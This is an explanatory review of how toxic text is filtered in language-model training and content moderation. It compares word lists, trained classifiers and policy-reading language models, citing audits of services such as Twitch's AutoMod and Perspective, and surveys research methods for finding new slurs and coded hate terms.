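Removing toxic text can make a model less biased. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes experiments with a small training corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the model's bias significantly and harmed its performance slightly. When the researchers removed the same number of non-toxic sentences, performance fell by about as much but bias fell by less. Part of the reduction in bias therefore came from removing toxic sentences specifically, not just from shrinking the corpus.

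The experiment also tested having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences, without changing their meaning, instead of deleting them. Only 0.42% of the sentences could not be rewritten. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

A model trained on less abusive text may also be worse at recognising abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Longpre and others, who found that toxicity filtering reduced a model's ability to identify toxic text and its scores on most kinds of question answering. Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of 4chan text, up to 25% of the data. The versions trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity.

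Models trained with 4chan text also wrote more toxic text at first, but they were easier to correct. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one trained on 10% 4chan text, before and after applying methods to make them less toxic. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Correction after pretraining | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
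|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Training on example answers | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| Training on preferred answers | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |

"Steering" means adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes, here to move it away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues think it works better on the model trained with 4chan because that model has a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so changing it has less effect on the rest of the model's activity. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. The benefit for steering peaked when around 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and adding more made the steered models more toxic again.

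These results support filtering for developers who release a model without further training. Most developers now train their models further, and the results suggest that removing every toxic page could be counterproductive for them. But Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards, and the best proportion of toxic pages could be very different for a larger model.

The experiment is also a poor test of word lists in particular. Its "clean" text was C4, which the Shutterstock list had already filtered, and the added text came from one notoriously abusive forum, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer put back the medical articles, song lyrics and pages about gay marriage that the list removed.

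In the *Deep Ignorance* (2025) experiments, a model trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons remained ignorant of the subject even when people tried to undo the safeguard. Filtering toxic text doesn't seem to give such lasting protection. A speculative explanation in the paper is that toxicity is a tendency and doesn't require precise knowledge. A model that has never seen a slur can still insult people in ordinary words.

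Knowing a particular slur is a matter of vocabulary, so a word filter might make a model less likely to use it. Dodge and colleagues note that T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex" because its English vocabulary came from the filtered C4 corpus. But a model can still assemble a rare word from smaller pieces, especially if a user has just typed it.

Even if keeping slurs out of the training data works, a stale list will keep out only old slurs. It will also remove pages that explain, quote or reclaim the listed words, from which the model could learn to tell abusive uses from other uses.

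## Whether models that read context can replace word lists

A word list treats "gammon" the same way in a recipe and in an insult. A model that classifies the whole message can in principle tell the two apart, and it can catch abuse that contains no listed word. People who work on moderation disagree about whether such models make word lists unnecessary.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoPE* that keyword filters "cannot accommodate context-dependent judgments" and that ordinary classifiers need costly retraining whenever a policy changes. They propose instead that platforms write their rules in plain language and have a small language model apply them. Willner co-founded Zentropi, a company that develops such models, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

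Some moderation systems use a short list alongside a model, much as Microsoft's moderation products combine custom lists with classifiers. Davidson and colleagues recommend a small, precise list over a large one, which suits this arrangement because the model can screen for whatever the list leaves out.

Another argument for keeping word lists is that people can inspect and contest them, as the compiler of *LDNOOBW V2* invites native speakers to do. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) want researchers to rely on tools whose versions, training data and labelling rules outsiders can check. A public list is easier to check than any closed model, but they don't defend word lists, which would fail their further requirement that a tool consider who is speaking.

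### How a classifier inherits a list's weaknesses

A classifier receives the whole message, but if its developers chose the training posts by keyword, it can keep a word list's gaps and also learn a misleading shortcut. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts collected by searching for hate words. Annotators had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences that contained certain neutral names for minority groups. A classifier that flagged every such sentence would be right 85% of the time, so training does little to make it use the rest of the sentence. On an ordinary website, where most mentions of gay people or Muslims are harmless, the same shortcut would usually be wrong.

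Updating the word list afterwards doesn't repair the classifier. Its developers would have to collect new posts, ideally including some chosen at random, and train it again.

### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, the moderation tool of the live-streaming site Twitch, shows how closely a classifier can resemble a word list. It uses machine learning to hold back chat messages for review, and streamers can set its strictness from 0 to 4. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it in December 2024 and January 2025. They set up streams that nobody else could see and had bots send more than 107,000 comments from four public datasets of hateful and harmless text. One bot recorded the messages that appeared in chat, and another recorded those AutoMod held back.

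At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It did worst on two datasets of implicit hatred, which is expressed through stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs. It caught 6% and 7% of the hateful messages in those datasets.

The overall figure isn't an estimate for ordinary Twitch chat, because most of the test messages came from these two datasets and a third dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers. But AutoMod also caught only 19% of the hateful posts in the fourth dataset, which were real social media posts that every annotator had called offensive.

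To test how much AutoMod depended on slurs, the researchers took 110 hateful posts that it had missed, none of which contained a slur. When they replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur, AutoMod blocked all 110.

Twitch's AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words, although Twitch's rules allow such words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around 20 sensitive words and phrases, including one that began "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These were deliberately hard cases, but across the four datasets AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16% of harmless messages.

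Most of the test messages that reached neither bot contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch removes these messages with a site-wide blocklist before AutoMod runs. Of the hateful messages caught with AutoMod's racism filter switched off, this apparent blocklist accounted for 37.4% of those about Black people, 6.1% of those about Jews and 8.6% of those about Muslims. A short list can therefore protect some groups much better than others, depending on which slurs its maintainers include.

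The researchers also gave Twitch's written rules to seven open language models and had them judge 10,000 of the messages, half of them hateful. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful messages, at least three times AutoMod's 24%. We calculate from the published scores that they also wrongly flagged between about a fifth and just over a third of the harmless ones, at most about twice AutoMod's rate of about a sixth. The models may have seen some of these public datasets in training, which would inflate their results.

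### Commercial moderation services

AutoMod's weaknesses are common among commercial services. *Lost in Moderation* reports on five services that other companies can build into their websites. The researchers sent them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows results for two of the four datasets. Civil Comments contains longer comments with mostly open hatred, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains social media posts with more implicit hatred. "Missed" is the percentage of hateful texts that a service let through, and "wrongly flagged" is the percentage of harmless texts that it flagged.

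| Service | Missed, Civil Comments | Wrongly flagged, Civil Comments | Missed, SBIC | Wrongly flagged, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 12.9 |
| Google | 1.8 | 58.4 | 22.4 | 50.3 |
| Microsoft | 28.1 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| OpenAI | 25.6 | 17.1 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| Perspective | 20.9 | 3.3 | 55.0 | 21.8 |

Every service missed more implicit hatred than explicit hatred, and OpenAI's and Perspective missed over half of the implicit hatred. Google's missed the least, but mainly because it flagged so much. It flagged 385 of the 400 statements in a separate set about Jews, half of which were hateful.

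The researchers then masked words in the misclassified sentences to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. Group names such as "gay" and "Jews" were among the words that contributed most to harmless sentences being flagged. In a sample of errors that the researchers read, 6% to 27% of false alarms, depending on the service, were neutral sentences with no apparent trigger except a group's name. Others were posts that used reclaimed slurs or argued against hatred.

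These results are for the 2024 versions, and the providers may have improved them since. Three of the five providers didn't disclose the date of their model, so their customers had no way to know how old the classifier's vocabulary was.

### Rules in plain language

A conventional classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled under a policy, not on the policy itself. In the newer approach, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) named, a language model receives the written policy along with each message.

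*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the steps. Software joins a task instruction, the policy and the message into a single prompt, q. The model returns a label, its reasoning and the probability that the message breaks the policy. The platform acts on the message if

p(violation | q) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the platform chooses. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more missed abuse.

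Suppose a platform bans the R-word only when someone aims it at a disabled person. If the platform later accepts The Arc's argument that the word demeans disabled people no matter who the target is, it can change one sentence of the policy. The new rule applies from the next message, without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two models of this kind, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI developed them from an internal tool it had trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements under a given policy. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

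The results are good but not decisive. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to judge each message under several policies at once and passed only if it got them all right. The larger safeguard model passed 46.3% of the time, and GPT-5, a much larger general model, passed 43.2% of the time. The scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would pass only about 48% of the time. Extra size didn't help on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, where the larger safeguard model had an F1 of 0.793 and the smaller one 0.799.

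OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a safeguard model. A platform with a stable policy and many labelled posts may therefore do better with a trained classifier. A safeguard model is most useful where the policy changes often or there are few examples to train on.

The policy given to the model also needs some detail. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports that longer policies drafted by an automated research system led to more accurate moderation than one-line definitions. In several areas of advertising, the longer policies recovered much of the benefit of rules written by experts. So "No slurs" is probably too short a policy, though a platform may be able to start from an automated draft when writing a better one.

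### Changing a rule and knowing a word

Rules are easy to change when a language model applies a written policy, but the model can't automatically interpret new words. If people coin a slur tomorrow, a policy against slurs already covers it, but a model whose training data ends today may not recognise it. Reclaimed words can cause the opposite problem, as the model may distinguish the hostile and friendly senses of "queer" while the policy doesn't specify which uses to allow.

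A maintainer can add a new word to the policy with an explanation of its meaning. An entry for "gammon" could have the model flag the word when it is used to insult a person and ignore it when it means food, which is far better than blocking the word everywhere. But the policy then contains a word list, and someone has to keep that list current.

Without such explanations, a small model may have little knowledge to draw on. OpenAI tested its safeguard models on short factual questions without web access, and the larger one answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% incorrectly. The questions weren't about slang, but the results suggest that the model often gives an answer even when it lacks the facts. If it wrongly labels a new slur as harmless, the abuse gets through however good the policy is.

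After informal tests of GPT-4 with ethnic slurs, Boicel (2024) argued in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* that a moderation system without frequent new data would struggle to keep up with words that groups are starting to reclaim.

### Tests on coded and recent words

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled more than 300 dog whistles, expressions with a hostile meaning for insiders and an innocent one for everyone else. GPT-3 could identify some of them, but its success varied widely with the type of expression and the group it targeted. Perspective tended to give hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when they contained dog whistles instead of slurs.

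*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk and colleagues, 2024) used language models for the harder task of separating coded uses of a word from innocent ones, and collected 16,550 coded examples. A word list can't make this distinction because the same word appears in both.

*Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) found a similar problem with young people's slang. It tested four language models on 100 recent expressions from games, videos and social media, and the models often failed to recognise harassment phrased in this slang.

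All these tests used older models, and newer ones have done much better. In Cui and colleagues' test on Chinese expressions, Gemini 3 Flash caught more than nine in ten of the harmful sentences, far more than GPT-4o. The claim that language models can't understand coded abuse is therefore out of date, but it is less clear how well they handle words that appeared after their training.

Web search should help with unfamiliar words, because a model can look them up instead of guessing. But a search works only if somebody has already explained the word online. The expressions in Cui and colleagues' test were all easy to find with a search engine, so a model with web access could probably have looked up most of them. A code word that a small group agreed on yesterday may not be explained anywhere. The model also has to detect that a search is needed, which is difficult when the code word is an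 ordinary word with a familiar meaning.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

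Websites that use Perspective need a replacement, but its closure creates a more lasting problem for research because nobody will be able to repeat measurements made with it or score a new model in the same way. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. To preserve some basis for comparison, the review also provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

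Comparisons were already unreliable because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which reduced the number rated toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a public comparison.

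Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change, but users couldn't choose between the current version for moderation and an older one for comparison. They can do this with a word list if its maintainers keep dated copies, and with a model they have downloaded, but not with a service that offers only the latest version.

Perspective's closure is therefore a good reason to use tools that users can keep, but a weaker reason to use word lists in particular. The Shutterstock list still works years after its maintainers apparently stopped updating it, but a list that still works can go out of date without anyone noticing. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers for new projects, and full disclosure of the prompts. Prompts matter because changing the policy can alter the results as much as changing the model.

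### Cost, speed, consistency and explanations

The table compares a word list with a conventional classifier and a language model that applies a written policy. The costs and times are for particular products in 2024–2026 and are only a rough guide.

| | Word list | Conventional classifier | Language model with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | $0 to about $1,000 per million short messages | Usually highest |
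| Time per message | Negligible | About 0.1 seconds for Perspective | Under 0.2 seconds for CoPE; longer for models that reason first |
| Same verdict on the same text | Yes, until someone edits the list | Yes, until someone retrains the model | Not always |
| Explanation | The matched word | Often just a score | Written reasons, which may be wrong |

At the 2024 prices in *Lost in Moderation*, classifying a million messages of 200 characters would have cost $200 with Amazon's service, $400 with Microsoft's and $1,000 with Google's, while OpenAI's and Perspective were free. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the price of the largest language models at cents per message. At one cent each, classifying 500 million messages a day would cost $5 million a day.

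Smaller models cost less to run. CoPE has 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. In its developers' own tests, it was at least as accurate as models about 100 times its size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* needs one H100, an expensive data-centre processor.

Speed matters most where a message has to appear at once, as in a live chat. Chakrabarti and colleagues consider anything slower than 0.1 seconds unsuitable for filtering before publication. They say only that CoPE takes less than 0.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, so by their own standard it may be too slow for some live uses.

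A language model may also give different verdicts on the same borderline post even when the prompt is identical, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Case as Judge*. Human moderators disagree with each other too, and Willner argues in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* that language models are more consistent than they are. The right comparison depends on whether the model would replace a word list or a human moderator.

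Lu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, propose a way to avoid inconsistent verdicts. One model extracts the main claim and any suspicious phrases from a post, and software then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the relevant cases, without changing the models.

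The system was tested on posts about hostility between men and women, in a dataset of 50,000 of which 10,000 had changed labels after a policy change. For the best categories, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1%. The test didn't concern slurs, but the case library has some of a word list's advantages. Moderators can see which cases determined a verdict and correct them one at a time. The library also needs similar upkeep, since old cases with outdated labels will keep counting toward verdicts.

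A model's written reasons are harder to rely on than a word list's explanation, which is always accurate but gives little detail. ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, welcomes the models' reasons in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a way for organisations to understand moderation decisions. But OpenAI warns that the safeguard models can invent material in their reasoning, including rules that aren't in the policy. With a word list, someone whose surname matches a caste slur can at least see the mistake immediately and appeal.

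### Combining a list with a model

The effect of combining a list with a model depends on which one makes the final decision. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 messages are abusive, and the list flags 120 messages, 80 of them abusive. Suppose a model catches 90% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and these rates are the same whether or not a message contains a listed word. Suppose also that a short list of unmistakable slurs flags 41 messages, 40 of them abusive.

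| Arrangement | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list alone | 120 | 80% | 67% |
| Model alone | 180 | 90% | 50% |
| Model checks only what the full list flags | 76 | 72% | 95% |
| Full list or model can flag | 224 | 98% | 44% |
| Short list or model can flag | 185 | 94% | 51% |

If the model checks only the list's matches, it removes nearly all the false alarms and needs little compute, because it processes just 120 messages. But it can't catch abuse that the list misses. If either the full list or the model can flag a message, recall is highest, but all the false alarms from both remain. Adding the short list to the model raises recall by four points without lowering precision, though the gain may be smaller in practice because a good model will rarely miss an unmistakable slur.

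An outdated list also reduces recall more in some of these arrangements than in others. Suppose the full list goes out of date and catches only 40 abusive messages instead of 80. If the model checks only the list's matches, recall falls from 72% to 36%. If either the list or the model can flag a message, recall falls only from 98% to 94%, because the model catches most of what the list now misses. A platform that uses a list to decide which messages the model reads therefore has to maintain the list as carefully as if it had no model.

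In some areas, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces computation by using a small, fast classifier with high recall to select messages on the relevant subject, which the slower reasoning model then judges. For slurs, the classifier would have to recognise abuse without listed words, so its developers couldn't train it only on posts found by keyword. They would also need to send the reasoning model a random sample of the messages the classifier doesn't select, to find out what it misses.

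For live chat or a small website, the most practical approach is probably to use a short list to block a few unmistakable slurs immediately and a model to judge everything else. The list gives moderators a few firm rules that they can explain and change right away, and it keeps working if the model's provider closes the service. Ambiguous words such as "gammon" and "queer" belong in the written policy, with their meanings, rather than on the blocklist, so that a match alone doesn't remove a post.

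## Finding new terms automatically

A maintainer has to learn that a new insult exists before adding it to a blocklist or to a policy that a language model applies. Several research teams have built software that searches large collections of posts for candidate terms. The software can save a lot of reading, but many of its suggestions are wrong, and it is much better at finding words to add than words to remove.

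### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

Words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same other words. A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents the contexts in which a word appears. Programs such as word2vec learn a vector for each word, often with 100 or more numbers, from a large body of text.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

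cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half of the formula multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b, then adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The answer is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because the formula divides by the lengths, a rare word can be as similar to a slur as a common one.

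In this invented example, each vector has only three numbers, which count how often a word occurs near "filthy", "deport" and "recipe".

| Word | Near "filthy" | Near "deport" | Near "recipe" | Similarity to the listed slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed slur | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Florb", a new slur | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| "Immigrants" | 3 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| "Turnip", used only for the vegetable | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.19 |
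| "Turnip", also used as a code word | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.54 |

The similarity for "florb" is (8×4 + 6×2 + 1×1) / (√101 × √21) = 45 / 46.1 ≈ 0.98. A program that proposed every word with a similarity of at least 0.75 would find the unlisted word "florb". It would also propose "immigrants", because people who hate immigrants use that neutral word in the same kinds of sentences as the slur. It would miss the code word "turnip", because the word's use in recipes makes its vector less similar to the slur's.

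*Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) describes using embeddings from German tweets to expand a list of 100 hateful German words to about 2,000. The longer list had an F1 of 75%, though that figure alone doesn't show how much the added words helped.

### Expanding a list of 749 words

*Evolving Hate Speech Online*, by Shiza Ali, Jeremy Blackburn and Gianluca Stringhini, describes a more detailed test. They combined six existing English and multilingual lists, then removed duplicates, non-English words and words that people mostly use harmlessly. Hatebase, for instance, lists "India", which would have led the program to propose the names of other countries because they appear in similar sentences. They ended up with 749 seed words.

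They then looked for similar words using word2vec, GloVe and BERT embeddings. BERT is a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They tried similarity thresholds of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, and chose 0.75 because it produced varied new words without too much redundancy. They checked every proposed word by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant.

Ali and colleagues tested each expanded list with two classifiers, a support vector machine and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The table shows each classifier's accuracy (the percentage of all tweets it labelled correctly) and its recall for hateful tweets.

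| List | Words | Accuracy, support vector machine | Recall, support vector machine | Accuracy, random forest | Recall, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words | 749 | 76% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Expanded with word2vec | 1,006 | 77% | 68% | 82% | 70% |
| Expanded with GloVe | 1,010 | 82% | 77% | 83% | 68% |
| Expanded with BERT | 1,433 | 82% | 70% | 85% | 93% |

The longest list raised the accuracy of both classifiers by six points. But people usually add words to catch more abuse, and recall rose in only one of the six combinations of classifier and expanded list, and fell in four, compared with the same classifier using the seed words.

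Some of the published figures also contradict each other. With the seed words, the random forest reportedly labelled 79% of all tweets correctly, but only 74% of the hateful tweets and 62% of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy can't be higher than both of those rates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Ali and colleagues also added the lists to several models based on BERT and tested them on six datasets. For four of these models, 24 tests compare the seed words with the longest list. Accuracy was higher with the longest list in 12 tests, the same in five and lower in seven. Models that already take account of context apparently gain less from extra words.

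Finally, they ran their combined system on 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663, including 65 that a commercial moderation service had missed. Most of those 65 contained new words, but one reads "typical sigma behavior", which few moderators would remove. "Sigma" is internet slang for a self-reliant man and can be a compliment or a joke.

### Did accuracy fall because language changed?

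*Evolving Hate Speech Online* also reports that a classifier from Davidson and colleagues, originally 90% accurate, was only 76% accurate on what the paper calls a newer dataset. Ali and colleagues conclude that language had changed and that lists need updating.

The two datasets are too close in date to support this. Davidson and colleagues released their paper in March 2017, so their tweets can't be later than that, and the "newer" tweets date from 2016 and 2017. The two collections may overlap, although some of the older tweets may go back several years because the team collected users' past posts.

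The datasets also have different labels. Davidson and colleagues separated hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, which made up about 76% of their dataset. In the second dataset, Ali and colleagues merged hateful and abusive tweets into one category, which made up 37% of the total, and counted the other 63% as normal.

These proportions affect how easy it is to get a high score. A program that called every tweet in the first dataset offensive would have been right about 76% of the time, and the classifier beat that by 14 points. Calling every tweet in the second dataset normal would have been right 63% of the time, and the classifier beat that by 13 points.

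The 90% figure may also be too high, because Davidson and colleagues trained their final classifier on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. Classifiers nearly always do better on text they were trained on. The 76% figure is hard to interpret too. It matches the support vector machine's accuracy with the seed words, but the paper describes that classifier as trained on the second dataset. If so, it wasn't an old classifier.

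The classifier learned from words and short phrases in labelled tweets, and most of the drop could have come from the change of labels and the move to unfamiliar text. The drop is therefore not evidence that a word list aged.

### Code words as a network

Embedding expansion looks for words that resemble known slurs. *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks* (Magu and Luo, 2018) looks instead for words that seem out of place. For example, "Google" appears in racist tweets alongside words it has little to do with in ordinary news articles.

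"Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks" studied tweets from the "Operation Google" campaign. It started from one code word, "Skype", which stood for Jews, and picked out 850 tweets that used it hatefully. It then tried to find ten other code words without using any knowledge of them.

First, they kept only the nouns in these tweets, since code words replace the names of groups. They removed openly negative words, which would make poor code words, and words that were too general or too specific. They also removed words already associated with antisemitism, such as "Holocaust". They did some of this filtering by hand.

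They then linked two words if both occurred in the same tweet, and measured how far apart the words were in embeddings from Google News. The result was a network of 1,129 words with 2,188 links. They ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, which is high for a word linked to other words with high scores:

x(i) = (1/λ) × Σ A(i, j) x(j)

Here x(i) is the score of word i, A(i, j) describes its link with word j, and λ is a constant. The ranking suits code words because people who used one often used several in the same tweet.

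Six of the ten code words came in the top 30, compared with two when Magu and Luo ranked words by frequency. "Google" came first. A seventh code word came 215th, and the other three were not ranked because the news embeddings had no vector for them. Magu and Luo report that the code words rose by an average of 134 places, but the average is 121 when calculated from their published ranks for the seven ranked words.

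Reading down a long ranking is tedious, so they also had a program pick out the most important cluster of linked words. The cluster contained ten words. Six of them made up five of the code words, and the other four were "blind", "don", "commie" and "youtube".

These are good results for a single starting word, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Someone had to recognise the first code word and find 850 hateful uses of it. The campaign was new and highly coordinated, and the researchers could check their answers against a known list. The test doesn't show how many false leads a moderator would have to check in a stream of ordinary posts.

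### Filling in the blank

An ordinary embedding combines all of a word's senses, which is why the invented program missed "turnip". In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by examining individual sentences to find slang for drugs, weapons and sex.

The method starts with plain terms, such as "heroin", and collects sentences that contain them. It blanks out the term in each sentence and uses BERT to predict the missing word. Many sentences are too vague to help, because almost anything could complete a sentence like "Why is it so hard to find ...?" The method therefore keeps a sentence only if one of the plain terms is among BERT's top five predictions.

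Each word in BERT's vocabulary then gets a score:

w(c) = Σ h(c, m)

In this formula, h(c, m) is the probability that word c fills the blank in sentence m, and the sum covers all the sentences the method kept. Words with high scores are likely slang.

The table shows how many of the first 10 and the first 100 suggestions were on reference lists of slang. The drug list came from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

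| Method | Drugs, first 10 / 100 | Weapons, first 10 / 100 | Sex, first 10 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 / 36 | 4 / 20 | 7 / 19 |
| The same without removing vague sentences | 3 / 26 | 3 / 15 | 5 / 15 |
| Magu and Luo's network | 3 / 19 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 11 |
| Word2vec | 1 / 9 | 3 / 18 | 1 / 9 |

The figures slightly understate the method's precision because the reference lists were incomplete. Zhu and colleagues examined ten of the supposed errors about drugs and judged only five to be wrong.

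They also tried to work out which drug each slang term meant. With 33 possibilities, the first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a random guess. Even a short list of likely meanings could help a moderator who has never seen a term.

But the method did much worse on hate speech, producing many false matches for racial slurs in preliminary experiments. Zhu and colleagues think this is because "pot" reliably means marijuana, while people in their data used racial slurs interchangeably with general swear words. BERT can suggest only words already in its vocabulary, so this version of the method also can't propose a newly coined slur that isn't there.

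Newer language models are better at the related task of recognizing when a known word is used as slang. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, found that these models can separate drug-related uses of words such as "smack" and "blues" from ordinary ones. That helps with terms someone already knows, but it doesn't find new ones.

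### Searching for unknown dog whistles

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested several methods of finding dog whistles. They gave each method a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how many of the rest it found.

The researchers used three collections of posts. The easiest had about 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle. The second had about 300,000 posts from Gab, where dog whistles are unusually common. The third had seven million tweets from 2017 to 2022, one million of which contained a dog whistle. This "realistic" collection still had far more dog whistles than ordinary Twitter because the researchers had deliberately added them.

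They also built a system called EarShot, which converts every post into a vector. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it then finds the most similar other post. In one version, a language model reads these similar posts and lists any dog whistles. In the other, a model first removes the posts that seem harmless, and a simpler program extracts keywords from the rest.

The table shows each method's best F0.5 score out of 100. F0.5 is like F1 but gives more weight to precision, so that human reviewers don't have to read too many bad suggestions.

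| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EarShot, language model lists terms | 23.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| EarShot, keywords from filtered posts | 14.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

EarShot did best everywhere, but its scores on Gab and Twitter were still very low. On Twitter, one in ten suggestions from the version that extracts keywords was correct, and it found only 1.5% of the missing terms. The version in which a language model lists terms found 60%, but a moderator would have to read more than 100 suggestions for each correct one.

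Although EarShot found a few newer terms on Reddit, newer terms were generally harder to find, which is a serious weakness in a tool for keeping lists current. The researchers' reference list may also have been in the language models' training data, which would inflate the results.

The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so current models would probably do better. A newer model scored high in Cui and colleagues' test, but it only had to judge sentences that contained the new terms, not search millions of posts for them, so its score doesn't show how much better current models would do.

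Many of the terms counted as correct would also be useless on a blocklist. The reference list includes "working class" and "public school", which some speakers use to hint at race but nearly everyone else uses literally. Sasse and colleagues recommend that people review the system's output before anyone acts on it.

### HALTT, a lexicon of words that changed

For HALTT, the most recent of these projects, Franzese and colleagues started with words from other people's lists. They wanted English words that had gained or lost an offensive sense while keeping a harmless one. The table shows how they narrowed down the candidates.

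| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge nine existing lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular words of at least four letters with a detailed Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Check the senses in Wiktionary and the number of uses in old and recent texts | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model judge the definitions | 522 |
| Have two larger models compare past and present offensiveness | 23 |
| Check the remaining words by hand | 19 |

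In the third step, the researchers kept only words with at least one sense that Wiktionary marks as derogatory or offensive and at least one neutral sense. Each word also had to occur at least four times in both the old newspapers and the recent online posts, but no more than 100,000 times in total. They dropped words with more than 30 definitions because these words would add too much noise.

The researchers then gave the small model, Qwen3-4B, each word's definitions without the word itself, so that it couldn't rely on the word's current reputation. The model classified whether the definitions included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. The result depended heavily on the prompt. Adding two solved examples and quotations from Wiktionary raised the number of words the model kept from 522 to 2,427, out of 2,503.

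Next, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash classified the 522 words twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in the role of a modern one. A word became a candidate if it was classified as offensive in one period but not the other.

The answers varied widely from run to run. Two runs of the same model shared about 20% of their candidates on average, and a run of one model shared about 5% with a run of the other. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and pooled its answers, which gave 48 candidates from Pro and 36 from Flash. They kept the 23 that appeared in both pools. The two pools must have contained 61 different words, so this rule discarded 38 that only one model had proposed.

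Franzese and colleagues rejected four of the 23 by hand, including "troll" and "yahoo". That makes the automatic steps look fairly precise, but it doesn't show how many real changes they missed.

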